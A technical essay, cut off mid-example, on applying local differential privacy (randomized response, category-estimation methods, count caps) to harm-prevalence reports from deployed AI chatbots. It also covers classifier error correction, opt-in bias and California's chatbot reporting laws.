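# Local differential privacy for usage reports from deployed AI models, and whether harm monitoring can work through the noise

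## What local differential privacy promises and what harm monitoring asks for

Local differential privacy gathers statistics about a group without learning any one person's true answer. Each person's software sometimes changes the answer at random before sending it. The collector knows how often this happens and can correct the total for it, but cannot tell whether any single answer is true. Google adopted the method in its RAPPOR collection system, and Apple uses it to estimate which emojis are popular, according to *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. For companies that run AI models, a harder use of such statistics is finding out how many users are coming to harm.

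OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares held, about 1.35 million people a week would be in the first group and 630,000 in the second, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot.

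A developer has good reason to want these figures, but a person who has typed a suicidal thought into a chat window has equally good reason not to want it recorded under their name. So suppose the developer wants to know only how many such users there are, not who they are.

### The coin-flip survey

A survey trick from the 1960s shows how this can work. Ask every user whether they showed signs of the harm this week, and have each one flip a coin in private before answering. On heads, the user tells the truth. On tails, the user flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A user whose true answer is yes then says "yes" three times in four, and a user whose true answer is no says "yes" one time in four. This is a simple case of randomized response. (In practice software would do the flipping, and a classifier would supply the true answer.)

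If 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, have the true answer yes, then on average 1,125 of them say "yes", and so do 249,625 of the others, for a total of 250,750. With no true cases, the average would be 250,000. In a correction called debiasing, the developer subtracts 250,000 from the total and doubles the remaining 750, because half of all answers are random, to get back 1,500.

The developer learns only a little about any one user from a "yes". Of the 250,750 people who gave that answer, only 1,125 are true cases, so the chance that a user who said "yes" is a true case is about 0.45%, up from 0.15% before the survey.

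In an older version of the trick, each person flips one coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes, but a "no" reveals that it is no. Local differential privacy has to hold for every answer a person might send, so the one-coin version doesn't satisfy it.

### The definition, and what ε measures

Write M for the randomizing rule. It satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true values x and x′ and any possible report y,

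Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

Local differential privacy guarantees that no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately* describes this as a type of plausible deniability. In the two-coin survey, a true case is three times as likely as anyone else to answer "yes" and one-third as likely to answer "no". So e^ε = 3, and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

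A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 0 the report is pure noise. The ratio is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. For a user with a 0.15% chance of being a true case, a "yes" that reveals as much as ε allows raises the chance to 0.4% at ε = 1, 7.6% at ε = 4 and 82% at ε = 8. All three systems could accurately be called "locally differentially private", so the label means little without the value of ε. That value also has to cover everything the user sends. Microsoft Research points out that a hundred independent reports, each at ε, together guarantee only 100ε.

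Central differential privacy applies the same inequality to published results. A trusted party or machine holds everyone's true answers, computes a total, and adds noise once, before release. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, no published result may be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. The US Census Bureau uses this approach. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the bureau stores the confidential data and protects the tables it publishes from them.

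NIST explains the difference between the central and local models by where a privacy barrier sits. In the central model, the barrier is between the data holder and the analyst who reads the results, so an attacker who breaks into the server gets everyone's true answers. In the local model, it is between each person and the data holder, so the attacker gets only noisy answers.

That extra protection makes counts much less accurate. In the survey of a million users, the coin flips alone give the estimate of 1,500 a standard deviation of about 866. If a trusted party counted the true answers and added one draw of the usual Laplace noise at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that each person must distort their own answer as much as a trusted aggregator would distort the whole sum, and the variances of all those distortions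 add up. For n users, the local error on a count grows with √n, while the central error stays near 1/ε regardless of n.

### Five monitoring jobs

People speak of harm monitoring as if it were one activity. It is at least five, and they need different things from the data:

1. Estimating the prevalence of a known harm: what share of users shows it this week?
2. Noticing a change: did that share move after the new model came out?
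3. Discovering an unlisted pattern: what is going wrong that no category covers yet?
4. Linking events across sessions: which of these conversations belong together?
5. Identifying an actor: whose access should the developer cut off?

Prevalence is a total divided by the number of users, and a change is the difference between two such totals, so neither requires anyone's name. Discovery is a less obvious case because a tally normally starts from a list of things to count, but discovery looks for patterns that many people share. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to find such patterns. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) ran it on a million conversations and used it, among other things, to watch for "unknown unknowns" when new capabilities launched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how the system works. Language models extract what each user asked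 for, and the system groups similar requests and drops groups with few chats (fewer than 50, for example). Further models then summarize the remaining groups and check the summaries for personal details.

Clio does not satisfy differential privacy, and *Urania* (2025) calls Clio's protections heuristic. But the same kind of discovery can be done with a formal guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a Google Research pipeline that clusters conversations and extracts keywords under differential privacy before a language model writes the summaries. Discovery is harder with local noise, but still possible. Apple finds popular prompts for its emoji generator by asking randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a given fragment of text, and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple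 can discover it.

A count does not show which requests are linked. Suppose ten requests, each for one piece of a cyberattack, arrive in a day. The total is ten whether they come from ten curious people or from one attacker, though the attacker is more dangerous. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and that bad actors may coordinate across accounts. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be scattered over many messages in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A phone could link its own user's sessions and send one noisy bit to indicate whether the combined pattern is present. The developer could use these bits to estimate how common the pattern is, but not to work out which sessions belong together, and no single phone could detect a scheme spread over twenty accounts.

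The definition directly rules out identifying an actor. Whatever rule the developer uses to flag users, the flag depends only on a user's noisy report, so the chance of flagging a true case is at most e^ε times the chance of flagging anybody else. At the survey's ε, a developer who accepts false flags on one user in 1,000 can catch at most three true cases in 1,000. Among the million users, that means at most four or five of the 1,500 true cases, mixed in with about 1,000 people flagged by mistake. A larger ε would let the developer catch more true cases, but only by removing the privacy protection the noise was meant to provide. Central noise imposes the same limit on anybody who sees only the published totals.

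### Where the noise sits

Whom the noise protects against depends on which machine first holds the true answer and who controls that machine, not on the mathematics.

When the model runs on the user's own device, the text never has to leave it. Under local differential privacy, the developer receives only a noisy answer, so the noise protects the user from the developer. Apple's emoji generator reports this way for users who opt in, and Vinjam and Narukulla (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose doing the same for operational reports from on-device language models in general. A noisy report still identifies its sender if it arrives with an IP address, so Odoh (2025), in *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme*, sends reports through a relay that hides the address. Prompts can also leak when the model runs locally. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026)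 lists runtime memory, application storage and a serving interface that several clients may share as places where this can happen.

Systems that collect data from users' devices can also add the noise centrally. In *Mayfly*, Bian, Cheu and colleagues (2026) collected travel statistics from more than 500 million devices. Each phone caps and summarizes its own data, then sends the result without noise to a server that sums the results in memory and adds noise at the end. The team rejected local noise because, with hundreds of millions of users, it would have hurt accuracy by a factor on the order of 10,000.

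A business customer can also keep the text from the developer by storing it on its own infrastructure or encrypting it with its own keys. If the customer also runs the model, the situation is the same as with a phone. OpenAI offers a weaker arrangement, in which its models still process each request on OpenAI's side, but the customer controls the stored content. Automated systems search that content for misuse, and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Adding local noise to those alerts would protect the customer against OpenAI's staff, as long as nobody looks at the request while the model is answering it.

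Most people use an ordinary cloud model, and there the prompt reaches the provider's servers verbatim, as *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) notes. By then it is too late for local differential privacy to protect the user against the developer. The server can still randomize a label before writing it to a log, using exactly the same coin flips, and that protects the stored record against a later breach, a curious employee or a legal demand. It does so only if no true copy survives elsewhere. By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its programming interface for up to 30 days, and they may contain prompts and responses as well as classifier outputs. A noisy label next to the prompt it describes protects nobody. (How long providers should keep such logs is in dispute: Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's zero-retention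 offer with Anthropic's plan to require 30 days for its most capable models.)

Noise that a provider adds when it logs usage also protects only past records. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to retain temporary and deleted chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). A court can order any provider that sees the unencrypted text to start keeping it, even if the provider added noise to its earlier logs. If the noise is added on the user's device instead, the developer would have to ship a software update to change that, and outsiders might notice the update.

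Under pan-privacy, a server receives true data but stores only a noisy state. Amin, Joseph and Mao (2019), in *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing*, place it between the central and local models. It suits a user who trusts the operator today but worries about a future subpoena, a change of owner, or a gradual change in how the operator uses the data. It can also require much less noise than randomizing every log entry. For example, the server can start a counter of flagged conversations at a secret random number instead of zero, add one for each flagged conversation, and add fresh noise when it publishes the total. A thief who copies the counter once learns the count only roughly, but one who copies it just before and just after a person's conversation can subtract to find that person's label. To survive repeated break-ins, the server must randomize again at every step. Amin and colleagues prove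 that the strict form of pan-privacy (the one defined by ε alone) is then equivalent to a form of local privacy, so the advantage in noise is lost.

Many proposals for private monitoring of AI models blur the line between noise added by the user and noise added at the log. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a scheme for "LLM telemetry" and "LLM logs" and correctly defines local differential privacy as noise that each user adds before sending. But it leaves unclear whether the user's device or the provider's log does the randomizing. The scheme uses randomized response for common events. For rare events, it outputs the true value, and an aggregator keeps the counts and releases only a bound. Users therefore have to trust the aggregator with the rare values, which makes this part of the scheme central differential privacy, not local. In its test, the scheme treats anything below 1% as rare,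 and all of OpenAI's mental-health figures are well below that. Those harms would get no local protection, and a developer who wanted to count them would get no estimate.

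## Choosing what each report says

The coin-flip survey asked whether a user showed signs of the harm that week. For this, a developer has to decide what a report contains, how much use it covers, what does the labelling and who sends it. A bad decision on any of these can spoil the estimate before any noise is added.

### Short labels and whole texts

A report could carry a yes/no flag for one harm, one of K categories (self-harm, fraud, none and so on), a severity score, a count of flagged messages, or the text itself. The more possible values it has, the more noise it needs. At the survey's ε, where e^ε = 3, the software can send the true answer 75% of the time when there are two possible answers. With ten categories this drops to 25%, because each of the nine false answers must be a third as likely as the true one. If the answer is a sentence, the same applies to every other sentence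 anybody might type, so the software almost never sends the true one.

A score from 0 to 10 needs ten times as much added noise as a score of 0 or 1, because the noise has to hide the difference between a 0 and a 10. The average is also ambiguous. Among a million users, 100 people at severity 10 and 1,000 people at severity 1 both give an average of 0.001. Reporting only whether the score was 7 or higher avoids both problems by turning the score into a yes-or-no flag. A count needs a cap because it has no natural maximum, and one user may send 400 flagged messages in a night.

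The text itself would be the most useful thing to report, since it might show harms that no category covers. Software can randomize it word by word. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions where words of similar meaning lie close together. The software moves that point a random distance in a random direction and sends a word near where it lands. Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, tried this on an invented profile of a woman. At ε = 100 the software changed her name but left "482 Maple Street" intact. At ε = 35 it produced gibberish. This method gives weaker protection as words get further apart in meaning, so these values of ε are not comparable with the ε of a yes/no flag. But there seems to be little room between text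 that identifies the user and text too garbled to be useful. The team also found that an exact implementation of one much-cited version of the method returned the original word 99% of the time in most of the experiments they repeated.

The privacy loss also adds up over the length of the text. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own ε, a text of n tokens uses nε in total. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) measured the effect of word-level noise on 22,043 Yelp reviews by 50 authors. At ε = 0.5 per word, an attacker who trained a classifier on the noisy reviews could still name the right author for 29% of them, compared with 63.5% with the original text. The reviews averaged 196 words, so the total ε for an average review was about 98.

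The other way is to randomize the text as a whole. A model encodes a document as a list of numbers, adds noise to them, and writes a new document from the result. Meisenbacher and Matthes did this to 120,000 news articles and then trained a classifier to sort them into four topics, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time with the original articles, 57.7% with noise at ε = 500 per article, and still only 87.6% at ε = 1,500.

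If each device had instead sorted its own article with the 94.5% classifier and randomized only the topic, an ε of about 1.5 would have matched the 57.7%, and about 3.6 would have matched the 87.6%. The developer would learn nothing about the article except its topic, but this test required only the topic.

For text-level noise, an ε of 500 is a worst-case bound, and the real leak can be much smaller. Li and colleagues showed a language model a rewritten text and two candidate originals, and asked which was the source. For two methods that add noise to a whole sentence, including one from the same family as the method in the news test, the model did little better than chance, even at an ε of 1,000 or more. The rewritten texts were also nearly useless for other purposes, which presumably explains the model's poor performance.

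*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise letter by letter to emails and clinical notes, and finds that language models can reconstruct ordinary words much more often than names and other identifiers. This suits someone who wants a useful answer without revealing a name. For harm monitoring, the method probably protects the wrong words, because a suicidal message can consist entirely of ordinary ones.

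So the device or server should classify each conversation and report a label instead of the text. Vinjam and Narukulla's on-device models would do this by reporting one of K topic clusters instead of the query. Clio already attaches short attributes to each conversation, such as its language and number of turns, and these would be easy to randomize. Clio also writes summaries, but Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such rich text.

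### Message, session or user

The measured rate of a harm depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, according to heise's article *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*. The two figures are compatible. If the affected users write as many messages as everybody else, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs, and the share is lower if they write more.

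Reporting every message weakens privacy, because the ε of each report adds to the total. Classifying single messages can also miss risks because, as OpenAI notes, the signs may be spread over many messages. A session is a better unit, but its length is arbitrary, since some people open a new chat for every question and others keep one going for months.

The user-day is usually the best unit. The software looks at everything a user did that day, decides on one yes or no, and sends one randomized report. The total then estimates how many people the harm touched, which is normally what the developer wants to know. (Somebody with two devices or two accounts still counts twice, unless the software can combine them.)

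But a longer unit changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, its mistakes are independent, and the software flags any user with at least one flagged message. A harmless user who sends 20 messages a day then has about a 2% chance of a false flag each day, roughly twenty times the rate for a single message. The chance of catching a true case also rises, so a classifier that catches only half of all harmful messages will catch about 97% of users who send five of them.

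The developer therefore has to measure error rates on the same unit as the reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of AI agents in production. Its correction needed the share of faulty turns that the checker caught, but the paper had only the share of problem patterns caught. It used that figure instead, and so calls the result an order-of-magnitude illustration.

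### What classifier errors do to a rare harm

Suppose 100 of a million users (1 in 10,000) show the harm on a given day. The classifier flags 90% of these users (its recall) and 1 in 1,000 of the others (its false positive rate), which is good by most standards.

The classifier flags 90 true cases and about 1,000 other people, for a total of about 1,090, or 0.109% of users. Only about 8% of those flagged are true cases. If the false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, the classifier flags another 100 people, as many as the harm affects in total. This increase happens without any rise in harm and before any privacy noise is added.

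A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Call the true prevalence θ, the recall r, the false positive rate f and the flagged share p. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and other people whom it flagged by mistake:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 1 in 10,000.

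The same formula debiases the coin-flip survey, with r = 3/4 and f = 1/4. In a real system, the developer applies it twice, first to correct for the coin flips and then for the classifier's mistakes. If 1,090 of the million users are flagged, about 250,545 say "yes". The first correction reduces this to 1,090, and the second reduces it to 100.

The difference is that the developer chose the coin's error rates and knows them exactly. The classifier's error rates come from a sample that people have labelled by hand, and they can change afterwards. Here is what the formula gives if the developer goes on assuming a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.10%, while the true number of cases stays at 100:

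| What has changed | Users flagged, per million | Estimated cases, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,090 | 100 |
| False positive rate rises to 0.11% | 1,190 | 211 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.09% | 990 | −11 |
| Recall falls to 80% | 1,080 | 89 |

For a rare harm, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. A loss of 10 percentage points in recall changes the estimate by 11 cases, while a change of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero.

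A developer who averages daily estimates of the number of cases should keep the negative ones, even though a negative count is impossible. Replacing a negative estimate with zero is harmless for a single figure, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so when it counts similar pairs of comments in scientific reviews. But it pushes an average upwards, because it raises some of the estimates that are too low and leaves those that are too high unchanged. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the corrected estimate was too high when prevalence was 5% or less and the false positive rate was at least 5%, largely because negative estimates were set to zero.

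Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough takes many labelled examples. The study of scientific reviews used 94 dissimilar pairs, of which its classifier got three wrong. A sample that small is fine for something common. To measure a false positive rate of 0.10% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a developer needs about 100,000 correctly labelled harmless user-days, and that standard error is still as large as the rate of harm itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate of harm takes about ten million.

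Someone also has to read those conversations to label them, which the system was meant to avoid. The developer could use conversations from volunteers or write artificial ones, but these may not resemble ordinary use. A larger model could label the conversations inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that hides the data from the server's operator, but that model makes mistakes too.

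An easier remedy is to reduce the number of false positives. Suppose a second, slower classifier checks every flagged user-day before the software sets its answer. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones, the million users now yield 81 true flags and 10 false ones. A 10% rise in the final false positive rate then adds one case instead of 100. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. The second adds little if, for example, both misclassify crime fiction as a confession.

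A classifier's error rates are most likely to change when a new model launches, which is also when the developer is looking for a change in harm. The new model phrases things differently, so a classifier that reads its replies may start to flag harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using the same measured error rates for several models assumes that the classifier behaves the same way on all of them. After a launch, the developer should measure the error rates again on conversations with the new model before believing any jump in reported harm. The developer should also measure them again for each new version of the classifier, and run that version alongside the old one for a while.

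Adding users doesn't help with any of this. For 900 million users, the survey's coin flips give the estimated number of flagged users a standard deviation of about 26,000, or 0.003% of users. A drift of 0.01 points in the false positive rate adds 90,000 flagged users, and the drift would still be 0.01 points with ten times as many users.

A flag rate near zero is not reassuring either. The checker in *Catching One in Five* caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper notes that, without independent human labels, that zero flag rate puts no upper limit on the true rate.

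### Who sends a report

If users have to opt in, the estimate describes only those who do. Suppose 20% of users in general agree to send reports, but only 10% of those in distress do. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users will then appear to affect 1 in 20,000, and collecting more reports will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Changes over time are more reliable than levels if both groups' opt-in rates stay the same, but a news story about chatbots and privacy could easily change those rates.

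The developer can reweight the reports by country, age or device type if it knows these for all users, but not by distress, which is what it is trying to measure.

Some users are missing because, for example, their phones are too old to run the classifier, and others are excluded by contract or policy. Clio's published results leave out business customers and everyone who reaches the model through the programming interface, so they don't cover harms that arise mainly there. Users who come to serious harm may also go missing because they stop using the product.

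Participating devices should report every day, including days when nothing happened. If they report only after a flag, the arrival of a report reveals that a flag occurred, however much noise the report contains. Daily reports also let the developer count how many users the total covers, so a missing report is not mistaken for a "no". Because users control their own devices, some reports may be false for reasons other than the added noise.

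### A duty that needs only a count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) specifies what operators of companion chatbots must report and what they must leave out. An operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis line. From July 1, 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year, and describe its protocols. The report may not include identifiers or personal information about users, and the office will post the data online.

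A cloud provider can count referrals by adding one to a single counter each time, without storing conversations, linking records or asking users to opt in. A report in 2027 covers the preceding year, 2026, so the counter should already be running.

The report counts referrals, so one person who sees the hotline number five times counts five times. The count is an exact record of what the operator did, but a much weaker measure of suicidal thinking. A company that shows the hotline number at the slightest hint will report more referrals than one that waits for a plain statement, even if suicidal thinking is equally common among their users. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred. That would have measured the harm more directly, but it would have been subject to all the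 classifier errors described above.

The law requires "the number of times" and doesn't mention estimates or noise. It is unclear whether a debiased total would satisfy it for a companion app that runs entirely on users' phones.

A newer California law, SB 1119, keeps the yearly referral figures but also requires things that no count can supply. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes it as requiring operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is slightly looser. From July 2027, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat to a child must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A phone could offer that connection without sending the developer any information.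 But once an operator has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

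## Randomizing one report and truncating large values

Once the software has its answer for the day, it must randomize that answer before sending it. The simplest case is a yes-or-no answer.

### Yes or no

Suppose the software sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. True cases then say "yes" with probability p, and everyone else says "yes" with probability 1 − p. Local differential privacy requires the ratio of these two, p/(1 − p), to be at most e^ε. A larger p means fewer false answers, so the software should use the largest p that the limit allows:

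p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, the software sends the true answer 73.1% of the time and the false one 26.9% of the time.

Let n be the number of users, T the number of true cases and Y the number of users who say "yes". Debiasing works like the correction for classifier errors, with a recall of p and a false positive rate of 1 − p:

estimate of T = (Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

In the coin-flip survey, p was 3/4.

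To find the error, notice that each answer is a biased coin with variance p(1 − p), whether or not the user is a true case. The variances of n such coins add up, so Y has a standard deviation of √(n p(1 − p)). Dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies this. After some algebra, the standard error of the estimated number of cases is

√n / (2 sinh(ε/2)),

where sinh(x) is the hyperbolic sine, (e^x − e^−x)/2. For the prevalence, divide by n, which gives 1/(2 sinh(ε/2)√n).

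If 1,000 of a million users are true cases and ε = 1, about 731 of them say "yes", as do about 268,670 of the others, for a total of about 269,400. With no true cases, the total would average 268,941, so the true cases add about 462. Dividing 462 by 2p − 1, which is 0.462, gives back 1,000. But the total also varies by about 443 from chance alone, so after the same division the estimate is 1,000, give or take 960. If the developer repeated the survey with fresh noise, about one estimate in seven would be negative.

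The standard error of 960 doesn't depend on the number of true cases, so it hardly matters for a harm that affects 100,000 of the million users. Quadrupling the number of users only halves the error in the estimated prevalence. The error is more sensitive to ε. The standard error of the count is about 1,980 at ε = 0.5, 425 at ε = 2 and 138 at ε = 4. When ε is 1 or less, √n/ε is a good approximation.

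Correcting for the classifier's mistakes as well raises the error from 960 to about 1,070, if the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, calculates the smallest error that any unbiased estimate can guarantee at a given ε, and proves that randomized response reaches it exactly for a question with two possible answers. So if each user sends one yes-or-no report, a different randomizing rule can't improve on that guarantee, and the developer needs more users or a larger ε to reduce the error.

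Pan also distinguishes between how many of these users showed the harm and how common it is in the wider population they came from, since a developer might want to know either. The second estimate also has sampling error, but for 1,000 cases this is about 32, which makes no visible difference next to 960.

### Lists of categories

A developer will usually want to track several harms at once, so the answer is one of K categories, including "none". The simplest method is K-ary randomized response, which extends the coin flip. The software sends the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

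Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, found a formula that covers this method and most of its competitors. Let p be the chance that a user in a category sends a report that counts towards it, and q the chance that a user outside it does. Debiasing works as before, with q in place of 1 − p, and for a rare category the variance of the estimate is about

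nq(1 − q) / (p − q)².

As with a classifier's false positives, almost all the error in the estimated count of a rare harm comes from people outside the category. For K-ary randomized response, the variance of that count is n(K − 2 + e^ε)/(e^ε − 1)². It grows in proportion to K once K is large, so a long list of categories soon makes the estimates useless.

Another method gives each category its own bit. A user in category 3 of 10 starts with a row of ten bits in which only the third is 1, and the software then flips some of the bits at random. Two users in different categories have rows that differ in two places, so ε has to limit what both bits together reveal. In the basic form of Google's RAPPOR, a 1 and a 0 have the same chance of flipping. Wang and colleagues showed that unequal chances give more accurate counts. A row has a single 1 and many 0s, so most errors come from 0s that turn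 into 1s. They therefore keep the 1 only half the time, which lets them flip each 0 less often, with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), at the same ε. The variance becomes 4n e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² for a rare category, whatever the length of the list. This is four times the variance for a yes-or-no question, so the standard error is twice as large.

Hashing is as accurate as sending a row of bits, but the report is shorter. Each device picks a random rule that sorts the K categories into about e^ε + 1 groups, which is four groups at ε = 1. It applies randomized response to its group number, then sends the randomized number with the rule. For each category, the developer counts the reports whose group contains it. The shorter report is useful when the categories are every web page somebody might visit. For 100 harms, the row of bits takes only 13 bytes, so there is little reason to shorten it.

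The most accurate method is subset selection. The software sends a random set of several categories, and each set that contains the true category is e^ε times as likely to be sent as each set that doesn't. With ten categories and ε = 1, it sends three at a time, and the true one is among them 54% of the time. Pan proves that with the right set size this method has the smallest possible total error over all categories.

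Here is the standard error for one rare category, with a million users and ε = 1. A single yes-or-no question would give 960.

| Method | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| K-ary randomized response | 1,905 | 5,841 |
| One bit per category, or hashing | 1,919 | 1,919 |
| Subset selection | 1,685 | 1,895 |

Wang and colleagues recommended K-ary randomized response for lists shorter than 3e^ε + 2 categories, which means up to ten at ε = 1 and 165 at ε = 4. For longer lists they recommended one bit per category, or hashing if the rows of bits were too long to send. They did not compare subset selection. K-ary randomized response is subset selection with a set of one, and Pan's result guarantees that a set of one is best only up to about e^ε + 1 categories, or three at ε = 1 and 55 at ε = 4.

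A reasonable rule is to ask about a single harm if it matters much more than the others, and otherwise to choose a method by the number of categories. K-ary randomized response suits lists of up to e^ε + 1 categories, and subset selection suits longer ones. One bit per category is an alternative to subset selection if simpler code justifies an error that is 14% larger with ten categories and about 1% larger with a hundred. Hashing suits lists of thousands. Pan recommends a modified version of hashing, the optimized count-mean sketch, whose total squared error with 100 categories at ε = 1 is 0.09% above the minimum.

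Sending every user the full list of harms is better than splitting the users into groups. Suppose the developer divided the million users into ten groups and asked each group a yes-or-no question about a different harm. Each group would have only 100,000 users, and the developer would have to multiply its estimate by ten to cover everybody, which gives a standard error of about 3,030.

All these methods assume that each user belongs to only one category, but a user may show signs of both psychosis and suicidal intent on the same day. If the software marks two bits, two users' rows can differ in four places, and the true privacy loss can reach 2ε. The software should either pick the more serious category or add enough noise to cover both.

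A long list also produces false alarms simply because it has many entries. Suppose a list has 100 harms, none of which affects anybody. With one bit per category, each estimate is zero give or take 1,919, but the largest of the 100 will typically be around 4,800. A developer who investigates the harm with the largest estimate will be investigating noise. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to judge a method by its variance on rare values.

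### One proposal, with numbers put in

Vinjam and Narukulla propose K-ary randomized response for the topic clusters that their on-device models would report. A local aggregator holds the reports until it has at least 1,000. The proposal doesn't specify K or ε, so this example assumes K = 100 clusters and ε = 1.

The software then sends the true cluster 2.7% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 reports, a cluster with no true queries receives 9.8 reports on average, one with ten receives 10.0, and one with a hundred receives 11.5. Chance moves these counts by about three, so the developer can't tell the three clusters apart. After debiasing, the standard error for a cluster's share is about 18 percentage points, so a cluster with 10% of all queries would be estimated at 10%, give or take 18 points.

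The developer can combine batches, but reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 341,000 reports, or 342 batches. The rate of a harm is usually far below one percent, and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 34 million reports. For that same error, the developer would need 3.7 million reports with one bit per cluster, or 920,000 with a yes-or-no question about a single harm. A minimum batch of 1,000 is therefore far too small to be informative, at least at these values. It may still save network traffic and hide when each query took place, but it doesn't reduce ε for any single report.

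It also matters whose reports are in the batch. Vinjam and Narukulla assume elsewhere in the paper that a user makes 30 queries a day. At that rate, an aggregator on one person's computer would take 33 days to collect 1,000 reports, all of them about that person. The proposal includes an accountant, a program that tracks the privacy budget and blocks reports that would exceed it. With a strict budget, such a computer might never send a full batch.

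The proposal makes a more definite mistake with histograms, such as the distribution of query lengths. It places each query in one bucket, adds Laplace noise to every bucket, and takes the sensitivity (the most that one answer can change the data) to be 1. But moving a query from one bucket to another lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2, as Wang and colleagues also find. With noise scaled for a sensitivity of 1, a system intended to provide ε = 1 provides ε = 2. Doubling the noise would fix the guarantee, but the standard error for a million users would then be about 2,830, compared with 1,919 for flipping the bits.

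### Counts and caps

Some quantities are naturally counts, such as how many messages a user sent or how many of them a classifier flagged. To randomize a count, the software first needs a cap, M, and reports any larger value as M. The one-bit mean mechanism of Microsoft Research then sends a single bit. For a user with count x, the bit is 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/M) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

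At ε = 1, the probability of sending a 1 is 27% for a user with a count of zero, 73% for a user at the cap, and in between for everyone else. With a cap of 50, a user who sent eight messages sends a 1 about 34% of the time. The mechanism is equivalent to adding a random step before the yes-or-no rule. The software turns a count of x into a "yes" with probability x/M, where M is the cap, then applies randomized response. To estimate the average count, the developer debiases the share of 1s and multiplies by M.

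When most counts are small compared with the cap M, that multiplication makes the standard error of the total M times that of a yes-or-no question, or about 960 × M for a million users at ε = 1. Doubling the cap then doubles the error, even if no user's count is near the cap. Microsoft Research's guarantee on the error of the average is also proportional to M.

Adding Laplace noise directly to each count has the same weakness. Its standard error at ε = 1 is about 1,414 × M, and it also did worse than reporting a single bit in Microsoft Research's experiments.

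Suppose 999,900 of the million users send an average of eight messages a day and never more than 50. The other 100 each use scripts to send 10,000 messages a day. The true daily total is about 9 million messages, including 1 million from the scripts.

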